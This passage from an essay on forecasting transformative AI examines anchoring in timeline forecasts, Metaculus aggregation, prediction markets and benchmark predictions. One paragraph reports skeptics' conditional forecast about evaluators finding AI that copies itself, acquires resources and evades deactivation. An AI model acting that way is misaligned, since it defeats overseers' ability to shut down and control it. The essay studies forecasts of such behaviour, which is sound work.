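$$T\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10\,T$$

If $T$ is five months, task length becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value. The table compares this curve with steady growth, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

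| Growth in task length | From 1 hour to 1 year | From 1 hour to 3 years | From 1 minute to 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 5 months | 55 months | 63 months | 84 months |
| First doubling takes 5 months, each later one 10% less | 34 months | 37 months | 42 months |

Under the accelerating curve, starting with an AI system sixty times less capable delays the result by only about seven months. A modeller could therefore badly misjudge current AI capability and hardly notice. By contrast, choosing the accelerating curve over the steady one brings the one-year milestone forward by 21 months.

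Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms and corrected errors, but he defended the acceleration. His side's main argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite task length by this measure, so if such a system is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. This is a fair reason to include acceleration somewhere in the curve, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. Lifland also said that the team's forecasts drew on judgment as well as on the model. If judgment can override the model, the model's agreement with the forecast is weaker evidence for the forecast.

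The team has since released a new model that lets readers enter their own values, including the requirement for an automated coder, which Kokotajlo lowered. In the simple table above, reducing the required length from three years to one brings the forecast forward by eight months with steady growth and about two with acceleration. His median moved by about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028, so on these assumptions the lower requirement explains less than half of the change. His full model is more complex, and only a rerun with the old requirement could give the exact share. Modellers could routinely show the effect of revised assumptions by publishing each update twice, once with only the new data and once with the revised assumptions as well.

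### Saying in advance what would change the forecast

Forecasters can avoid reading new evidence to fit their existing forecast by stating in advance how a given result would change it. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a pilot survey, asking 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times faster before 2029, and how their answers would change if AI systems achieved certain results by 2027.

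They measured progress by "effective compute", which counts both increases in computation and improvements in algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much computation, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has increased fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

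| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition about month-long projects reduced the gap between the two groups from 12 points to 2.5. Almost all of the change came from the superforecasters, whose odds rose by a factor of 2.5. Both groups said they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, since many already expected it by 2027. A record on RE-Bench would therefore be poor evidence that either group should have changed its forecast.

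Since forecasts for success and failure must average to the present one, stating the first commits a person to the second. Suppose a superforecaster holds the two median views in the table and gives AI a 25 percent chance of succeeding at month-long projects by 2027. If AI falls short, her forecast should drop to

$$\frac{0.08 - 0.25\times 0.18}{0.75} = 0.047$$

or about 5 percent. If she still says 8 percent, she has ignored a result that she had said was informative. People may be readier to imagine the success that would alarm them than the failure that should reassure them, which is a further reason to ask for both answers.

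Superforecasters and experts agreed about month-long projects but not about the consequences. In the pilot, both groups forecast four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. Superforecasters gave each a median probability below 0.5 percent, and experts gave each more than 18 percent. Both groups raised their forecasts when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters disagreed about that. People can agree in advance on what counts as evidence for an event and still define the event differently.

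METR warns that the sample was small and that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians are fragile. The pilot also tested only the first half of the safeguard. It showed that forecasters can say how they would update, and that their answers nearly converge on one question, but not that they will update as they said. The organisers would have to return to the same 18 people once the results are known to check that. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way for experts to produce linked sets of such questions, which would give more occasions to hold forecasters to what they said.

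The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration have already said how much one particular finding would change their forecast. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says they gave about a 1 percent chance that METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. If that happened, they said, their estimate of existential risk would rise from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. After such a finding, anyone could compare their new estimates with that figure to see whether they moved as far as they said they would.

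## Anchoring on what AI can do today

Nobody can yet score a forecast of transformative AI, but we can now compare many forecasts of AI results a few years ahead with what happened. Those comparisons show whether forecasters stay too close to what AI can do when they make the forecast. That mistake causes small errors when progress is steady and large ones when it compounds.

### Straight lines and doublings

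Suppose the best AI system can complete two-hour tasks, the best one four months ago could complete only one-hour tasks, and the task length doubles every four months. A forecaster notices that the last four months added an hour, so she predicts another hour for every four months to come.

| Time from now | Doubling every four months | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 hours | 3 hours |
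| 1 year | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| 2 years | 128 hours | 8 hours |
| 3 years | 1,024 hours | 11 hours |

After four months her forecast is 25% too low, which she could put down to noise. After two years it is too low by a factor of 16. The error is even larger when she forecasts a date, as people do in a timeline. Two years from now, systems will complete 128-hour tasks, but her line doesn't reach 128 hours for 42 years.

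If she redraws the line after four months, using the latest gain of two hours, she will expect 128-hour tasks 21 years after her first forecast instead of 42. If she redraws it again four months later, she will expect them less than 11 years after that first forecast. Her dates keep moving earlier in large steps, although the growth rate never changed.

Some measures of AI don't compound. A test score, for example, can't pass 100 percent, and a straight line can fit part of its rise well. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems' predictions with those of superforecasters. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best AI system had an error score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081, with AI improving by about 0.016 a year. Extending that trend in a straight line put parity in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute's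 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The straight-line forecast was roughly right, though the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment because the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024.

The LEAP panel expected slower progress than the trend line implied. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2033. Matching the score doesn't count as beating it, so these forecasts could still prove right. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that many panelists who chose early dates thought the benchmark favored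 AI. One superforecaster expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard", so a late date need not result from anchoring.

### Forecasts that were too low

In 2022, XPT participants forecast AI performance on three tests and the year AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes.

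| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams up to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the 2025 olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated all four results, superforecasters by more. Better language models raised all four together, so the errors should not be counted as separate mistakes. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. If one advance produced them all, the chance could be as high as 2.3 percent by the superforecasters' forecasts and 8.6 percent by the experts', which is low but not remarkable for the experts.

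The MATH forecasts also depended heavily on the starting score. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, recalls that the Minerva system raised the best score from 7 to 50 percent in July 2022, around when XPT participants were making their first forecasts. Superforecasters initially gave only a 5 percent chance that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55 percent, but they raised their forecasts later in the tournament. AI experts were more optimistic from the start, perhaps only because they had already heard about Minerva.

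Steinhardt commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a forecasting platform. In 2021, its forecasters predicted a score of 12.7 percent on the MATH benchmark for mid-2022, and the result was 50.3 percent. A year later, their median forecast for MMLU in mid-2023 was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two existing systems would give 74.2 percent. One participant suspected that Hypermind's charts, which displayed the current score, had led uninformed forecasters to predict lower scores. That would be anchoring on present performance, but it is only a guess because Hypermind had no comparison group that couldn't see the score. Steinhardt saw the same scores but slightly overestimated the 2023 MATH result.

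More recently, LEAP experts underestimated progress in competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a survey from November and December 2025 that included forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. In the original paper, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the best model without external tools solved none of them. The median LEAP expert forecast a best score of 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

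The benchmark's organisers keep changing its problems, and a later set could be harder. A reader of the institute's post also pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a 14 percent chance of solving each problem would get at least five right about one time in twenty. The result therefore probably reflects a real improvement, but 33 percent is a rough measure of it. The panelists were also forecasting the highest score that any model would reach, and with so few problems, the highest of many scores can be well above the typical one by chance.

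The forecasts for METR's 80 percent time horizon look low, but it is too early to call them wrong. This measure is the length of software task, in human expert time, that an AI system completes 80 percent of the time. When LEAP's survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

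We can't tell how the experts reached their forecast of 3.4 hours. It implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months. But if the horizon had been doubling every four months, extending the latest gain in a straight line would have given almost the same forecast, 3.1 hours, while continuing the doubling would have given 6.4 hours.

Panelists' longer-range answers are more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the 80 percent horizon would reach eight hours. The table compares each group's median answer with the date its forecast for 2026 implies.

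| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | 8 hours if the same doubling time continues | 8 hours on a straight line | 8 hours in the group's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2027 | 2029 | 2037 |

Superforecasters' answers fit a straight line, and the experts and the public expected progress to fall below that line. These are medians of separate questions, so it may be that no single panelist held both views, and an expert may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown. But a forecaster who anchors on today's level and finds eight hours hard to imagine would give the same answers.

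### Forecasts that were too high, or both

People who follow AI closely have often forecast too much progress, whereas anchoring on current AI should lead people to forecast too little. Epoch AI graded 421 people's predictions of AI's results for 2025. Half of these people expected HLMI by 2030. The last column gives the rise that the median forecaster expected as a percentage of the actual rise, which anchoring should keep below 100 percent.

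| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Share of the rise expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
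| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

Forecasts for FrontierMath also shifted when the starting score changed. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score jumped from 2 to 24 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 percent above it afterwards. Forecasters may have anchored on the new score, or they may have rightly treated the jump as evidence about the speed of progress. Some of the overshoot may come from the 24 percent figure itself, which OpenAI measured. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7 percent.

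Revenue is the clearest case of a misleading starting number, because the survey gave forecasters that number. The $4.7 billion figure included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the December total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains around 40 percent of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in one year, which few people expected.

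Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made the same error. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she forecast $17 billion and must have got there by multiplying the number given in the survey. She had overestimated nearly all the benchmarks. For December 2026, she forecast an annualised $110 billion for the three companies together. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI alone above $40 billion in August. Anthropic had more than tripled its $9 billion in the first quarter, so together the two had passed $67 billion.

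Progress in 2025 was slower on most measures than Kokotajlo and Lifland's *AI 2027* scenario, published that April, had predicted. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They had expected the SWE-bench Verified record to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted.

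They got 65 percent by averaging across categories; averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 percent. METR's 80 percent horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in one central run of their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained an error. They also now think AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than they had believed. A forecaster who overrates current AI will overestimate future AI too, even if she is right about the rate of growth.

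In a later update, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace it had predicted, and used 75 percent as a working figure. The team had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, so the higher estimate doesn't show that AI progress sped up.

The grade also doesn't measure what each author believed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the scenario placed it in early 2027.

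The team also uses the grade to make new forecasts. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it calculated that an automated coder would arrive in 2028 if events kept to 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The team later said that at 75 percent, the date would be mid-2027. This method corrects the scenario's speed but keeps its sequence of events, so the new date still depends on the original scenario. If a later step is much harder than the scenario assumed, early progress won't reveal it.

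### Anchoring, caution or surprise

Anchoring on current performance can't explain the XPT results by itself, because the tournament also produced large errors in the opposite direction. For 2024, superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Across the 38 resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. Forecasters who generally stayed too close to the present should have beaten that rule, because their forecasts would have moved at least partway toward the outcome. However, many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favors the rule.

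Individuals also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts failed too, although it was far more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The forecasters seem to have had trouble judging which trends would continue.

Caution can explain some individual underestimates. Many people in the 2025 survey underestimated the Cybench result because they thought AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test. They were cautious about what companies would report, so their forecasts are weak evidence of how capable they expected AI to be.

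If forecasters had been cautious in general, their 80 percent ranges should have contained the result more than 80 percent of the time. For the five benchmarks in the survey, the ranges contained it about 81 percent of the time on average, and for revenue only 58 percent. This is weak evidence about calibration, because fewer than half the respondents gave usable ranges and each question had a single outcome, but it suggests that the revenue forecasters were surprised rather than cautious.

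Surprise explains most of this record better than anchoring does. Minerva, o3 and the growth in revenue were all unusually large jumps, and they surprised enthusiasts as well as skeptics. Anchoring probably added to the error where organisers supplied a number, as with the outdated revenue figure. A survey team could measure how much anchoring contributed by showing a random half of respondents last year's score first and the other half this month's, then giving everyone the full history of scores. Both halves would have the same information, so any difference in their forecasts would come from the number they saw first.

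A forecaster can also anchor on a growth rate. The Astral Codex Ten retrospective on Cotra's 2020 model, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, says she put algorithmic progress at 30 percent a year when it was really 200 percent. She based her estimate mainly on one paper about an older, easier image-recognition task, and she rounded the figure down. She allowed for compounding, but over five years 30 percent growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and 200 percent growth multiplies it by 243, so her estimate of the efficiency gain was too low by a factor of 65.

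### Short-range accuracy and long-range views

The XPT gives little support for a general rule that forecasters who have underestimated AI's test scores should bring their timelines forward. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. These comparisons concern risk rather than the date of transformative AI, but Epoch AI also found no significant difference in accuracy between people with earlier and later HLMI forecasts (p = 0.39).

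One reason is that people can agree about test scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. The two differ largely over how much benchmarks reveal about progress toward HLMI. If Erdil already expected a high score, it gives him little reason to change his date. But someone who forecast a late date because they expected slow benchmark progress should move it earlier if scores are high.

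The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and domain experts gave it 9 percent.

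## Anchoring on other people's forecasts: platforms and prediction markets

On Metaculus, a forecaster can look up the combined forecast of nearly two thousand people for when AGI will arrive. If she moves her own estimate toward theirs because they may know things she doesn't, she is learning from them, but if she moves it only because she saw their number first, she is anchoring. Her final answer ends up closer to the crowd's in both cases, so it doesn't show which she did.

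### How Metaculus builds its date

Metaculus takes each user's latest forecast and gives recent forecasts more weight. It ranks forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest ($n$), and the forecast at rank $k$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\sqrt{k}}$. On yes-or-no questions, the community prediction is the weighted median. On date questions, Metaculus uses the weights to combine everyone's probability distributions into one and displays the median of that distribution.

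Recent forecasts get much more weight than older ones. On a question with 1,800 forecasters, the 57 most recent have half the total weight. When one of the AGI questions had 298 forecasters, its median moved from 2043 to 2039 within a week, after fewer than twenty new forecasts. The newest 18 of 298 have about 43 percent of the weight, so a few people can move the date by years even if nobody else updates. A sudden move in the community date is therefore weak evidence that forecasters in general have changed their minds, and a stable date doesn't show that they have all reconsidered and kept their forecasts.

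When a question opens, Metaculus hides the community prediction so that the first few forecasts don't "ground" or bias later ones. The hidden period is usually two or three days, according to Metaculus's notes on its scoring system, but can last weeks in some tournaments. After that, everyone can see the prediction except users who hide it in their settings. The older of the two AGI questions opened in January 2020, so anyone who visits it now can see the community's predicted date before entering their own.

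Forecasters also have a good reason to stay near the crowd, because few of them can beat it. Metaculus used to score people against the community prediction, and most got negative scores. Forecasters have less reason to defer on AI questions. At one point, the community's average Brier score, a measure of error, was 0.126 across all questions but 0.237 on those about AI, close to the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50 percent every time.

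### How a crowd counts the same evidence twice

Suppose five forecasters, each using their own evidence, predict 2030, 2035, 2045, 2060 and 2080. They then see the median, 2045, and each moves halfway toward it. Their new answers are mid-2037, 2040, 2045, mid-2052 and mid-2062. The median hasn't changed, but the range has shrunk from 50 years to 25.

A reader who treats the new answers as independent will trust them too much. The uncertainty of an average falls with the square root of the number of independent estimates, so with the spread halved, five forecasters appear to provide as much evidence as twenty would with the original spread.

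The order in which people arrive can also skew the median if each person moves halfway to the median on display. If the same five people arrive in order from the earliest predicted date to the latest, the final median is 2038, but in the opposite order it is 2060. The hidden period addresses this problem, because five people who can't see each other's answers give a median of 2045 in any order. Recency weighting also helps by reducing the influence of whoever answered first.

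None of the five has necessarily made a mistake. Someone who thinks four other people are as well informed as she is should move most of the way to their view. But she, or a reader, would be wrong to treat the resulting agreement as new evidence. Forecasters may also converge because they have exchanged arguments, and changing a date in response to a good argument isn't anchoring. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes users learning from the reasoning that others post in the comments.

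Controlled experiments can separate these cases by hiding other people's answers from a random group. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a study of social influence by Lorenz and colleagues (2011) as evidence that seeing others' predictions can reduce the diversity of opinion and make the combined answer less accurate. The subjects in that study answered factual questions, not questions about AI. The XPT doesn't provide such a comparison for AI forecasts, because it had no group that worked without seeing other people's numbers.

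The XPT's superforecasters could also look up the Metaculus date. Their question about advanced AI used much the same tests as Metaculus's stronger AGI question. They finished at 2060 when Metaculus's date was 2040, so they didn't copy it, but they could have moved toward it. For example, a group that would have said 2080 on its own and then moved halfway to 2040 would also finish at 2060. Metaculus could test whether seeing its date shifts forecasts by hiding it from a random half of newcomers to its AGI questions until they had entered a forecast.

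### What the two AGI dates did

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users to forecast when a single system would be able to do several things an educated person finds easy. The system must solve the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam from images, explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and explain what it is doing. A stronger question, about the "first general AI system", adds requirements to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, show expertise in many fields, and assemble a car from instructions.

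The table gives the community's median dates. Most of those from before 2025 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The figure for early 2026 is from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), and the others are from Metaculus.

| When | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
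|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| About a year before The Decoder's article | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| After GPT-4, 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | |
| Early 2026 | | 2033 |
| July 2026, one copy of the question list | August 2028 | October 2032 |
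| July 2026, another copy | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The two copies of Metaculus's question list from July 2026 differ by almost a year on the weaker question and by two years on the stronger one. They may come from different days, or one may contain an old value. Without knowing which is right, we can't tell whether the forecast date for the weaker question has moved later or slightly earlier since October 2025.

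The large shift toward earlier dates took place by 2023, and much of it happened within about a year, when both dates moved about 17 to 26 years earlier. The people answering also changed. The Decoder reports that the weaker question went from about 20 forecasters to 747, so the 2050 date reflects the views of a very small group that later lost most of its influence to new forecasters. The community date is therefore a poor record of how any individual revised their forecast, unlike the published dates of well-known forecasters.

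Since 2023, the dates have mostly moved later. Between The Decoder's article and February 2025, a span of roughly two years, the weaker date moved 21 months later, about what a constant yearly chance of success would produce. The full distribution in the later record suggests that forecasters saw more than a little progress, although the change in the date alone could be read as a sign that they saw little.

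In August 2025, Metaculus users gave weakly general AI a 25 percent chance of arriving by January 9, 2026, a 50 percent chance by April 2027 and a 75 percent chance by June 2030. By late July 2026 the question was still open. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, about 36 percent of it fell on dates that had passed. Removing that share and rescaling the rest puts the median in mid-2029. Both versions of the July 2026 median are earlier than this. So even if the median moved to August 2028, which looks like growing skepticism, either the forecasters had become more optimistic than they would have been if they had only ruled out the dates that had passed, or more optimistic people had joined.

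The median also obscured a change earlier in 2025. Between February and August, the median moved six months earlier and the 25 percent date moved two weeks later, but the 75 percent date moved 21 months earlier, from March 2032 to June 2030. The main change was that people put less probability on later dates.

### Could anyone have seen the move coming?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, expected AGI well before 2050 and had argued that the Metaculus date was too late. When the date moved from 2052 to 2035, in 2022, he said that Metaculus had updated toward his view. Some forecasters objected that he had never put a number on "too late" and didn't post scorable forecasts. One of his defenders conceded that he hadn't clearly stated his view before the move, then withdrew the concession after finding an earlier public prediction. The defender also argued that thinking Metaculus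 wrong about one very hard question isn't a claim to better judgment in general.

Whether Yudkowsky deserves credit is separate from whether the crowd was biased. Someone who has only the information behind a sound forecast can't predict which way it will move on average. Someone with different beliefs about AI will expect the crowd to move toward those beliefs, and will sometimes be right. Yudkowsky's success would suggest that he knew or guessed something the crowd didn't. His success would show anchoring only if the crowd had the same evidence and was slow to use it.

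One correct call also provides little evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the crowd was slow to update. A slow crowd with a date that is too late would next move earlier 80 percent of the time, say, and a sound crowd 50 percent of the time. After one move in the predicted direction, the observer should raise the 20 percent to

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{0.2\times 0.8+0.8\times 0.5}=0.29$$

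The size of the move might justify a slightly larger update. One of Yudkowsky's defenders similarly argued that the episode called for only a small update, because nobody had Yudkowsky's full probability distribution.

The record gives some support to the idea that the crowd updates slowly. The weaker date moved earlier three times in a row, from 2050 to 2042, 2028 and 2026, as it would under partial adjustment. However, three moves in the same direction happen by chance one time in four, and the dates of the readings are arbitrary. The run also ended in 2023. If forecasters had still been adjusting to the language models of 2022, their dates should have kept getting earlier, unless disappointing news or the passing of time cancelled out the effect. The excess-movement test could give stronger evidence, but it requires more than a handful of medians.

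### Prices that stand still

Traders in a prediction market can profit by correcting a stale price, which might make these markets less prone to anchoring. Manifold's play-money market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's stronger AGI question. Its expected year was 2036.0 in April 2025 and 2036.4 a year later. An expected year is a mean, and a small chance of very late dates raises it, so it can be later than Metaculus's median year without contradicting it.

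The price thus moved by about four months over a year of AI news. But Manifold showed the same 23 traders and the same volume, 12,000 units of play money, on both occasions. The price barely moved because hardly anyone had traded, so we can't infer from it that anyone's beliefs stayed the same.

In markets with more traders, prices can be sticky for other reasons. One is that a bet on a distant date ties up money. Suppose a "yes" share pays $1 in four years if AGI has arrived, and a trader could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere. A certain dollar in four years is worth 85 cents to her today. If she thinks AGI has a 50 percent chance, she will pay up to 43 cents for either a "yes" or a "no" share, so she buys neither when the "yes" price is between 43 and 57 cents.

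Now some news raises her probability to 60 percent. She will buy "yes" below 51 cents and "no" when "yes" costs more than 66. If the price is 55 cents, she had no reason to trade before the news and has none after it, so the ten-point change in her belief doesn't affect the price. By the same arithmetic, a "yes" share could stay as high as 14 cents even if every trader was certain that it would pay nothing. An exchange that pays interest on the money traders have committed would narrow the range of prices at which they have no reason to trade.

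Manifold's markets on AGI deadlines show the effect in a cruder form. *Will we get AGI before 2026?* was one of a set of markets, one for each year, which at one point priced AGI before 2038 at 79 percent and AGI before 2039 at 78 percent. Those prices can't both be right, because anything that happens before 2038 also happens before 2039. A trader could buy "yes" on 2039 for 78 and "no" on 2038 for 21, spending 99 on a pair that pays at least 100 whatever happens. But the guaranteed profit is only about 1 percent, and she might have to wait at least twelve years for it.

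Another distortion is peculiar to AGI. A trader may expect money to be worth less to her after AGI arrives, because goods will be plentiful or because she will be dead. If a dollar then is worth a fraction $v$ of a dollar in a world without AGI, a trader with probability $p$ is indifferent at the price $q$ where

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=v\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $p$ is 50 percent, the price is 33 percent when $v is one half and 9 percent when $v$ is one tenth. Someone who expects AGI to make capital more valuable would have a $v$ above 1 and would pay a price above her probability. A change in these expectations can move the price when nobody's timeline has changed, or cancel out the effect of a change in timelines.

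Real-money prices are hard to interpret, partly for this reason. TechBullion, which gives no trading volumes, reports that in January 2026 traders on the exchange Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40 percent chance of achieving AGI by 2030. It also reports a Polymarket price of 9 percent for AGI by 2027. That price could come from traders who thought AGI unlikely, or in principle from traders who gave it even odds but thought their winnings would be nearly worthless. The first explanation is much more plausible for a date so close, but for a date in the 2030s we couldn't tell from the price alone which was right.

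The wording of a question also affects the forecast. TechBullion reports that Metaculus users gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033, which suggests a little over a 30 percent chance that at least one developer reaches it by 2030. Kalshi's traders gave a higher chance to OpenAI alone, which can't be likelier to reach a milestone than all developers together. Either the traders were more optimistic than Metaculus's forecasters or the two groups were forecasting different events. The events could differ because a company can declare that it has AGI without showing that its system can assemble a car.

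Strict wording can make forecast dates later in the same way. A system might have every ability the weaker Metaculus question requires, but nobody may test it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game from the 1980s. Forecasters who expect this should give later dates than they would for the abilities themselves. Loose wording has the opposite effect. Seven traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76 percent chance on the stronger question resolving for a system that the market's creator wouldn't call AGI. Seven people's play-money bets are weak evidence, but they illustrate how a forecast date can stay the same because traders are studying the rules rather than the technology.

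### When the other forecaster is a language model

Forecasters can now ask an AI system for an estimate. If many of them consult the same few systems, they could all anchor on similar estimates without seeing each other's answers. Spiro looked for signs of this using 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability on each, then subtracted the outcome, 0 or 1, to get an error.

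The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research and concludes that the models act as a single oracle. But this measure exaggerates how similar the models' forecasts are. Every model's error on a question includes the same outcome, so the errors will correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Two forecasters who picked numbers between 0 and 1 at random would have an error correlation of 0.75 if half the questions resolved "yes". All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

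Spiro then asked whether the models had influenced people. He took 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 and compared the community prediction before that month with the one after February 1, 2023. Forecasts shifted toward the models' later forecasts (r = 0.20), but they also shifted toward the truth. After allowing for that, the community closed an estimated 2.3 percent of its gap with the models, which was not significantly different from zero (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.3 percent, p = 0.36).

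Spiro stresses that the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. The result does count against a large effect, at least among Metaculus users in those first months. But Spiro collected the AI forecasts in 2025 from models that didn't exist in early 2023, so those users couldn't have seen them. He had to assume that ChatGPT would have given similar numbers.

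His last comparison suggests that any starting point people and models share may be older than the models. On questions from before ChatGPT's launch, people and models tended to overestimate the same topics (r = 0.87 across five topics), and both had an average error of 25 percentage points on technology. The resemblance disappeared after the launch, but the change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92), and the technology comparison rests on only 16 questions before the launch and 8 after it. If the pattern is real, the models probably learned human habits from their training text, and a forecaster who checks her view against a model may get back errors she already shares with other people.

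None of Spiro's tests concerned the date of AGI, and the models he used are now old. In his data, the community's Brier score was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161 (lower is better), so a forecaster would have been less accurate deferring to the model than to the community. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* now rates specialised AI forecasters as equal to or better than the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) disputes such claims, noting that Metaculus's professional forecasters still beat individual bots in May 2026 on questions whose answers nobody yet knew.

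As AI forecasting systems improve, deferring to them becomes more sensible, and their influence on forecasts will probably grow. Metaculus leaves bots out of its community prediction by default, but it can't leave out people who consult a bot before forecasting. It also offers its own forecasting tool, Autocast. Hanania writes in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* that Autocast will forecast almost any question a user types in. He and a Metaculus employee asked it whether AI will kill 80 percent of humanity by 2100, a question on which no forecaster, human or AI, has a track record.

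## Why these patterns arise, and what else could produce them

A forecaster may keep a date for too long because thinking takes effort, because she has published the date, because she has never seen evidence that she was wrong, or because her job depends on that date. Depending on the cause, we should expect different forecasters to revise their forecasts at different times. A group's forecasts can also be too early or too late because of who joined the group, even if none of its members anchored on anything.

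### Four causes and what each predicts

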